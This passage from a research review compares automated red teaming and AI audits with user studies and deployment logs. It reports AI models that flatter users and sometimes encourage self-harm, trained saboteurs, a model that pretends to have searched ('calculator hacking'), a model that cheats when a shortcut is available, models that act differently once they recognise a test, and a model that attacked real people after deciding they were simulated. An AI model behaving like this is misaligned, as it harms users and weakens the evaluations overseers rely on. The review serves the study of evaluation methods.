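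An external codebase had the opposite effect in two of the four pairs, lowering the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other. The remaining two pairs already scored too low to fall much. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) had found that real deployment material made audits more realistic without significantly changing how often reward hacking occurred. None of these resources changes what the target model can do, so a low score may mean only that the auditor did not know what to try.

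Anthropic's Bloom automates more of the planning. A researcher names one behaviour, and language models work out what it involves, invent scenarios, play the user and any software tools, and score the results (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Bloom measures how often a known behaviour appears, while Petri is meant for exploring.

To test Bloom, the researchers instructed ten models to each display a different quirk, such as promoting itself. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from normal models. The exception was the self-promoting model, which promoted itself about as often as the normal model did. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour that someone has described, but the researchers did not test whether it would notice one that nobody had described.

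For the same behaviour, Bloom's coverage depends on which model invents the scenarios and which carries out the conversations. In a test of political bias, GPT-5 mostly wrote neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Another test compared a normal model with one altered to grow more enthusiastic during a conversation. Their scores differed by about 1 point on Bloom's 10-point scale when GPT-5 carried out the conversations, compared with about 6 points when other models did. Gupta and colleagues say that they generally do not know how common a behaviour is, so they cannot calculate how much of it Bloom misses.

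A trained attacker can also pursue goals that it never saw in training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, attackers became better at achieving such goals, including some that ordinary content filters rarely cover. This makes them more flexible than a fixed list of prompts, but a person still has to supply each new goal.

Other systems add categories of harm to their own lists, which seems to contradict Gaikwad's third step. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a system that reads research papers and creates a new category when at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. *BraveGuard* (2026) searches open sources for new risks, attack patterns and types of failure, then turns them into tasks for testing agents. Its search can stop when it has collected enough documents or finds no new keywords.

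Both systems can find gaps in their lists, but only from published material. Harms that researchers have not written about will remain missing, and the requirement for five papers or scenarios may delay adding harms that they have only begun to study. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* says that the same process could in principle draw on databases of security flaws. This might shorten the delay for attacks, but those databases would contain little about bad advice to parents.

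*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws more directly on the experiences of people who have used AI. A language model writes categories of harm based on complaints in Reddit posts about AI, and describes what went wrong and how it affected people. The researchers then compare the result with a list of risks that experts compiled.

These systems differ in what they leave to people:

| System | What people provide | What models produce |
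|---|---|---|
| Petri | Seed instructions and the list of things to score | Settings, conversations and scores |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour | Scenarios, conversations and scores |
| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* | Goals | Examples of each goal, attacks and criteria for success |
| *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* | Published research | New categories of risk and tests |
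| *Move Fast and Mend Things* | Posts by users | Categories of harm |

Gaikwad's claim about automation should therefore be narrower. Automated systems can identify harms missing from a threat model if they have access to evidence that its writers did not use. More attempts with the same goals and information do not provide that evidence.

### Personas and human red teamers

Giving the attacker different personas can also broaden automated red teaming. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote attack prompts from the point of view of either a red-teaming expert or a regular AI user. This increased the attack success rate by up to 144 percent over an existing automated method while keeping the prompts varied. A later version (*PersonaTeaming*, 2026) lets developers choose a persona or have a model generate one.

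A higher success rate does not show that the personas revealed new kinds of harm. The personas rewrite existing prompts, so whoever chose those prompts has already influenced what the personas look for. Each persona is also limited to what the model knows about the kind of person it represents. Simulated users tend to be more uniform than real ones, and simulated experts may be too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' risk estimates varied less than human experts' estimates, although estimating risk is a different task from red teaming.

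Human red teamers do not automatically provide the missing perspectives either. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that few of the 15 red teamers interviewed used research on users to decide which harms to look for. Some said they tried to act as proxies for users, as usability inspectors do. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Adding another red teamer with the same background may add little coverage, as with usability inspectors.

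In Park, Barreto and colleagues' *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tested AI shopping assistants both with and without help from other AI agents. The agents suggested scenarios, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With their help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions could also narrow what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with few changes. If several people follow the same suggestions, each may try a wider range of attacks while the group's attacks become less varied overall.

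A direct test of coverage would give people and an automated attacker the same system, let both decide what to look for, and compare the kinds of harm they found. None of these experiments does that. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* and Wallace and colleagues compared success at fixed challenges, and Park and colleagues compared people with and without AI assistance.

In an experiment at Anthropic, a person and an automated auditor assessed the same models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work without trying to hide it, and prepared two harmless models for comparison. The automated auditor, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

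The researcher classified all five models correctly. Petri's summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its notes on individual transcripts had almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in the overall results because many other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for different kinds of misbehaviour. One useful score was for unprompted bizarre behaviour, a category broad enough to include behaviour nobody had specifically asked about.

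The harmless models in this experiment misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The threat model included sabotage from the start, so the experiment did not test whether a person would think of a harm that Petri's seeds and scores did not cover. The automated search had already found the sabotage, and the person noticed which transcripts mattered.

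## What user studies and deployment records find that simulation did not

Some harmful behaviour gets through every pre-release test and becomes obvious only when people use the product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI then published an account of the tests that had failed to prevent this, including a trial with real users.

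### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

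The update had already gone through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
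| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, so running the same offline tests on more prompts would probably have changed little. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

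The user trial involved real people but missed the problem because of what it measured. People often like answers that agree with them, and a thumbs-up does not show whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

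Training had the same weakness. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial therefore judged the model partly by the kind of approval it had been trained to seek. Each change had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, much as the problem with the telephone banking service appeared only when someone checked a balance and then tried to make a transfer.

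The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some were concerned about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well. In usability terms, this is nearer to a wrongly dropped prediction than to a miss, although the testers' description, "slightly off", is too vague to count as a hit under strict matching.

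OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence rests on judgement and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

This is the company's own account, and it does not give the number of people in the trial or how strongly they preferred the new version. It also does not mention simulated users, which might have exposed the problem if a judge model had checked the conversations for sycophancy. A public test called Spiral-Bench did this a few months later, with a language model playing a person who was, for example, manic or drawn to conspiracy theories. GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than GPT-5 in that test, but the test did not include the withdrawn April version, and the problem was already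 well known by then.

### Harms that build up over long conversations

A tester who reads one reply at a time may miss harm that builds gradually over a conversation. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of people becoming highly confident in outlandish beliefs after extended conversations with chatbots, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026).

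*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 categories of behaviour and used a language model to label the messages.

People expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages and showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70 percent. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both talked longer and said such things.

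People expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 percent.

These percentages come from people who came forward because they had been harmed, many through a support group, so they do not describe ordinary use. The logs also don't show what each person would have believed without a chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports initial evidence that people and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. If they do, it would be misleading to treat either as the sole source.

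Only the companies have the records needed to estimate how common these situations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from real traffic:

| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
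| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.07 percent would be about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent about 1.2 million. These figures estimate how many people in a vulnerable state use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Some people showed more than one sign. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

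### Can simulated conversations reproduce these harms?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models by replaying real conversations. It uses 589 extracts from the logs of 18 people. Each extract ends with one of the person's messages, a new model writes the reply, and a judge model scores it. The test then discards that reply and continues from the original conversation, so the person's next message is always the one they really wrote.

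| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbot | GPT-4o in the replay | GPT-5.4 in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than the original chatbots, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Part of the reason is that the researchers picked extracts in which the chatbot had behaved badly, so a second attempt by the same model would tend to look better. The replay also left out the system prompts and the memory of earlier conversations that may have influenced the original replies, so it may underestimate how often such behaviour occurs in real products.

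The researchers also added 350 earlier messages before the extract, and the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. OpenAI lists long conversations among the areas where it is working to strengthen its safeguards.

A replay uses real people's words but cannot show how those people would have responded to a different chatbot. If GPT-5.4 had calmed someone down in its third reply, that person might never have written the tenth message. A simulated user can respond to what the model says, though not all of them do. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a script of 30 messages, one for each day, in which a stressed and isolated man drifts into psychosis. The researchers sent the same messages to fifteen models, so the man got worse no matter what the model told him.

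*AI Psychosis* (2026) instead built simulated users that imitated people's posts on Reddit and had them exchange messages with three models for 34 turns. The researchers had no real conversations between those people and a chatbot, so they used simulation and couldn't check whether the people would have reacted the same way.

These simulations run for 20 or 30 turns, longer than the median conversation in the 19 people's logs, which had only 14 messages. But those people exchanged more than 20,000 messages each on average, sometimes over months, and the simulations have no such history.

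Simulated conversations can therefore bring out the same kinds of chatbot behaviour once researchers know what to look for. None of these studies shows that simulations reproduce how often the behaviour happens, how it develops over months or how it affects the person. *DelusionEval* did not compare its replays with simulated users, so it cannot show how much a simulation would have missed.

Even a perfect simulated user might be talking to a different system from the one people use, because automated tests usually reach a model through its API, the connection software developers use, instead of the website or app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran the same 14 scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT website. A language model played the user in every conversation, and research assistants copied its messages into the website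 by hand.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. The difference for GPT-5 was smaller and went the other way. When the researchers tested one API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, though the main results were the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used. A developer cannot simply correct for the difference between interfaces, because the API made GPT-4o look worse than the website did in this study, while *DelusionEval*'s replay made it look better than the original conversations did. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*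 (2026) reports a similar problem with benchmark scores.

### Testing the same applications in three ways

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared fixed prompts, human red teamers and ordinary use in a pilot of its ARIA programme. Under the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks an application's claimed capabilities, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: planning a meal, planning a trip and discussing a television series without spoilers.

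Model testers sent the same prepared questions to each application. For meals, they asked eight times about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, usually with a different restriction, such as a nut allergy or a limit of $50. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, such as by including a prohibited ingredient. Field testers planned a meal that suited their own diet or tastes and could chat for as long as they wanted.

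Experts then annotated the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) converted the answers to scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application would not do its job reliably:

| Type of test | Travel application | Television application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
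| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. But the type of test that gave the highest score within a column differed from one application to the next. Model testing alone would have made the travel application look almost free of problems and the meal application look much worse than people found it.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three explanations for the meal application's scores. Field testers may have overlooked problems that the experts noticed, the application may have struggled with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The published scores count against the first explanation. Experts answered the same five questions about both kinds of test, and their answers averaged 6.30 for the model tests but only 2.84 for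 the field tests, so the experts also saw fewer problems when people planned their own meals.

The television application shows the opposite pattern. The experts gave its field tests an average of 2.88 on those five questions, lower than the 3.74 they gave its red teaming. The published field score was higher mainly because users found the answers unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. The users' score for having seen spoilers was 0, but the experts scored rule violations in the same tests at 3.26. Users may have missed some spoilers, but the two scores are not fully comparable because NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation.

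The pilot was small, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the scores have no margins of error. Some of the meal application's highest scores came from very few conversations. The scores are also averages, so readers can see that results differed between tests of the same application, but not which harms only one test found. Future rounds could help identify those harms, since NIST already asks red teamers whether they produced any harmful result outside the assigned scenario.

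OpenAI's October 2025 figures allow another comparison, between tests on difficult conversations and estimates from real traffic. Both measure how much a new version of GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses. The reductions in the last column are calculated from the pass rates that OpenAI published:

| Type of conversation | Estimated reduction in real traffic | Failure rate on difficult tests | Reduction on difficult tests |
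|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% |

The tests correctly indicated that the new version was better, but for two of the three subjects they showed a larger improvement than real traffic did. OpenAI says it built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. That may explain the difference, because a new model can improve greatly on those cases and less on others. OpenAI produced both sets of figures itself, and says that the reduction for self-harm followed additional safeguards as well as the new model.

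### Limits of evidence from real users

Waiting for deployment to reveal a harm means letting it happen to someone. One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Researchers can reduce the risk by using invented situations, as Bean and colleagues did with medical scenarios, but then they do not observe people in real distress.

Finding rare harms also requires many participants. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has about a 50 percent chance of including none of them. A trial would need about 4,300 users for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and it could still miss the harm because the chatbot might respond well to that person.

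Searching the logs of a large service avoids this problem but produces many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.01 percent. A detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other messages would flag about 1,090, only 8 percent of them correctly. In Moore and colleagues' study of the 19 people's logs, human reviewers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the language model flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 it flagged for violent thoughts.

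Users may not report a harm they do not recognise, such as flattery or a misread answer about painkillers. Even a careful reader of the logs may miss the danger, because OpenAI says signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages.

Reading such logs also intrudes on people's privacy, and protecting that privacy can make a test harder to repeat and less realistic. For *DelusionEval*, software removed identifying details, and eight members of the research team then checked the extracts by hand. They could not reliably check the longer conversations, so they did not release them, even though the added messages had made the models behave worse. The software sometimes replaced a first name with a full name and a professional title, which may have hinted to the models that they were being tested.

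Public incident databases avoid some of these difficulties by collecting harms that someone has already reported. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, point out that these databases rely on news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the AI Incident Database's reports are almost all in English, and that incident counts reflect what people report more than what happens.

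Allaham and colleagues gathered 42,853 articles from 27 countries to include more regions, yet every article was in English and none came from Latin America. Their collection shows how hard language bias is to avoid, although they did not measure that bias in the databases. Coverage was also uneven by subject. In North America, 50.9 percent of the articles about negative impacts covered societal risks, while 14.1 percent covered cognitive risks, which include mental and emotional harm.

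*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how such biases add up. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it, and the report has to reach the database. If each step happened 20 percent of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 harms would be recorded. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

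Harms that develop slowly are especially likely to be missing from the databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. None of the incidents included a child's own account. Moore and colleagues' logs capture gradual harm much better, but the researchers excluded eight non-English logs. A developer who combined the logs with the databases would still have little evidence about people who use AI in languages other than English.

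### A worked check of a synthetic red team

A developer can use user studies and deployment logs to check what a synthetic red team misses, as long as nobody treats them as a complete list of harms. For example, a red team might find 60 kinds of harm in a chatbot, while user studies and logs find 50. The developer compares the lists strictly, so "bad medical advice" does not match "reassures a parent who has left out a second medicine". If 30 harms match, the red team missed 20 of those found in the studies and logs.

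| | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by both (hits) | 30 |
| Found only by user studies and logs (misses) | 20 |
| Found only by the red team (undecided) | 30 |

Thoroughness is 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent. The developer should examine each of the 20 misses to separate chance misses from structural ones, which might depend on months of earlier conversations or on the language the user speaks.

The red team's thoroughness of 60 percent is measured only against the 50 known harms. Suppose that user studies found 28 of these and logs found 34, with 12 in common. The other 38 came from only one source, so Chao's formula for two sources gives ½ × 38² ÷ (2 × 12), or about 30 more harms that both sources missed, for a total of about 80. If none of the red team's 30 undecided findings were among the missed harms, its thoroughness would be 30 ÷ 80, or 38 percent. If all of them were, it would be 60 ÷ 80, or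 75 percent.

Calculating validity as 30 ÷ 60 at this stage would be wrong because it would count every undecided finding as a false alarm. Each undecided finding needs a targeted test, as in falsification testing. If the harm is one that an attacker would seek, the developer can send the red team's prompts to the released product through the interface people use. If the harm would arise in ordinary use, the developer can search the logs for similar situations and give people tasks that might trigger the harm, with invented details so that nobody acts on dangerous advice.

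Suppose these tests confirm 18 of the 30 findings. Validity is then at least 48 ÷ 60, or 80 percent. Thoroughness should stay at 60 percent, because the 18 new harms came from the red team's own list. Adding them to both the numerator and the denominator would raise thoroughness to 48 ÷ 68, or 71 percent, even though the red team still missed the same 20 harms. The remaining 12 findings are probably false alarms, although some may be harms too rare to appear in the tests.

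## Where the comparison between the two practices holds and where it fails

Researchers have compared only a few synthetic red teams with real use. The usability record can help fill that gap, but only by analogy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Usability inspectors missed many of the problems that users had.
2. They missed them partly because they relied on their own idea of the user instead of observing one.
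3. Synthetic red teams do the same.
4. Synthetic red teams will therefore miss harms of the same kind.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because the same mistake may matter less in a different setting. Inspectors may miss half of the problems in a paper mock-up, but a developer cannot infer from that what share of a chatbot's harms a simulation will miss.

### Testing the premises

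Inspectors missed many of the problems that users had. In CUE-4, chance could account for nearly all of the reviewers' misses, but inspectors of other working websites still missed about half of the users' problems.

The reason inspectors missed these problems is less certain. Lauesen and Musgrove mainly blame developers' explanations of a mock-up and the habit of checking it screen by screen. Neither is exactly a wrong idea of the user. In Jacobsen and John's walkthrough study, only a small share of the misses came from wrongly judging that users would manage. But analysts also guess what users want when they choose tasks, and both analysts in the study missed every problem caused by the lack of a feature users wanted.

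Developers also inspect programs by reading the code, and Lauesen and Musgrove say good reviewers find around 90 percent of the bugs and report few false ones. These reviewers have to predict the behavior of a computer rather than a person. The contrast with usability inspection fits the idea that imagining users is the hard part, although Lauesen and Musgrove give no data for the figure and the two kinds of inspection differ in other ways.

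Whether synthetic red teams make the same substitution depends on the test. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) clearly does, since Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. The researchers chose that model after five of their own experts rated how realistic six models were in ten scenarios. Those experts were comparing the simulated users with their own idea of users, so that idea also influenced the choice of simulator.

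An automated attacker looking for dangerous instructions does not have to represent an ordinary user. Replaying real conversations also mostly avoids replacing real users with simulated ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from ChatGPT, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. Like *DelusionEval*'s replays, this keeps the user's real words but leaves out their reaction to the new reply.

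One advantage of simulated users over imagined ones is that they write messages researchers can compare with people's. Bean and colleagues made such a comparison in a medical experiment, and their simulated users did not reproduce the drop in correct choices about the level of care that occurred when people used the chatbots. This is direct evidence, in at least one case, that simulated users miss problems real users have, and it does not depend on the analogy with usability inspection.

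### Objections to the analogy

A synthetic red team tests the real system, whereas many usability inspectors had only a sketch. The reviewers in CUE-4 also worked on a real system, a live website, and nearly matched the user tests. But they were people who might book a hotel room, and they could get confused by the booking form themselves. A synthetic red team simulates the user's half of the conversation, so it has no real user to confuse. A closer parallel to CUE-4 would be a human red teamer asking a chatbot about their own medicines.

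For harms that attackers seek, a working attack is enough to show that a vulnerability is real, even if no ordinary user would write the prompt. The argument from usability inspection therefore does not apply to a large part of red teaming.

However, a failed search does not prove that the system is safe, especially against kinds of attack that nobody included in the threat model. Gaikwad notes that decades of better automated codebreaking never produced side-channel attacks, which recover a secret key from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Some attacks also depend on how a victim responds. A red team can show that a chatbot will write a scam message, but finding out how many people would fall for it requires testing it on people or modeling them.

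Models can try far more cases than people can, but more runs mainly catch chance misses and can also make a test less realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* gave Petri's auditor 235 turns per audit, spread over several attempts, instead of 30. The paper reports that the worst attempts brought out more troubling behaviour than a similar budget spent on making a single attempt realistic, but looked much less like real use. This may help in finding attacks, but it is a poor way to learn what ordinary users will encounter.

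Large numbers of cases are more useful when the cases come from real use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 came out. This was a new behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The finding is retrospective and concerns one fairly common behaviour, but nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance.

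Simulators are also improving. *TRACER* (2026) describes a trained simulator whose conversations people could not tell from real ones. Shown one of each, they picked out the real user 49.5 percent of the time, compared with over 98 percent when a general-purpose model played the user. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators mistook simulated users of coding agents for the real ones in 46 percent of their judgements, which is not reliably different from guessing.

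Developers who only prompt a general-purpose model may not get this benefit. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 tended to write long, heavily hedged messages that sounded like an assistant's. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored very low on realism when playing a customer, while a much smaller model trained for the role did well.

A simulated user can also seem human without having human difficulties. A simulated parent, for example, could write exactly like a parent and still always remember to mention the second medicine. *SimulatorArena* (2025) scores separately how closely simulated users' messages resemble real ones and how well they bring out the same behaviour in the assistant. Even resemblance is hard to measure. General-purpose models matched people's style more closely than the simulator in *MIMESIS* did, yet a judge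 model found them easier to tell from people.

Finally, user tests are an imperfect standard. In CUE-4, the user-test teams missed 34 of the 106 problems that the review teams reported, or 32 percent. The review teams missed 35 percent of the problems that the user-test teams reported, so neither list is a good standard for judging the other. As before, though, an incomplete standard casts more doubt on the false-alarm figures than on the miss figures.

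### What a false alarm means in red teaming

Unlike a usability inspector's prediction, a red team's transcript proves that the system produced the output. It doesn't show whether users would encounter that output in ordinary use or whether it would harm them, so a developer has to investigate those questions separately.

GPT-5.5 provides an example of the first. In ordinary Petri audits it sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. *Improving Evaluation Realism* traces this to an unusual combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. That combination did not arise in more realistic audits, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the channels it had been given. The emails were genuine behaviour, but they were poor evidence of how the model acts in everyday use.

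Calculator hacking is an example of the second. It occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so many people must have encountered it. The model deceives users by acting as if it has looked something up, but someone who only needed a correct sum may not have been harmed.

Prompts chosen because they made a model misbehave are a poor guide to how often models misbehave. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that previously led its models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used these to predict whether kinds of prohibited content would become more or less common with a new model. When the rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of conversations predicted it correctly 92 percent of the time.

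Replay also makes errors. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the actual rate, probably because the test environment did not match the real one. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model.

### Models that recognise a test

The biggest difference between the two practices is that a language model may detect a test and behave differently, while a booking form works the same way for an inspector as for a guest. This makes synthetic red teaming harder than usability inspection.

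When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

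Models can also identify tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. It scored each model by how reliably it rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. However, a model may not use this ability unless asked.

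Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, tools that read the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

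A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same statement hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and it measures the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model noticing one.

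*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested similar announcements on four models in six languages. Telling the models that a conversation was a scored safety evaluation changed their behaviour about three and a half times as much on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. Red teamers mostly use harmful prompts, so their results may be especially sensitive to whether a model is told it is being evaluated.

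A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss a real danger as a false alarm.

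### Whether realistic simulation prevents recognition

More realistic simulations make models less likely to say they suspect a test, but capable models can still tell most simulations from real use. In one experiment in *Improving Evaluation Realism*, Petri's auditor drafted each message or tool result, and a copy of the model under test pointed out what looked artificial. The auditor revised each draft 11 times, and the audit continued with the version the copy rated most likely to come from real use.

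The researchers then showed the tested model a finished audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

| Model tested | Audit chosen as more realistic | Average score for voiced suspicion (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66%, rising to 83% | 24, falling to 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12%, rising to 35% | 13, falling to 2 |
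| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3%, rising to 11% | 19, falling to under 1 |

Opus 4.7 almost stopped mentioning tests, yet when asked, it still picked the real conversation 89 percent of the time. A developer who relied on how often the model voiced suspicion would think the problem was nearly solved. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not have been thinking about it during the audit, so the true level of recognition probably lies between the two measures.

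The experiment does not isolate the effect of realistic users, because the auditor also invented the tools' results and the rest of the setting. As the conversations became more natural, they also drifted from the behaviour the researchers wanted to test, particularly with GPT-5.5.

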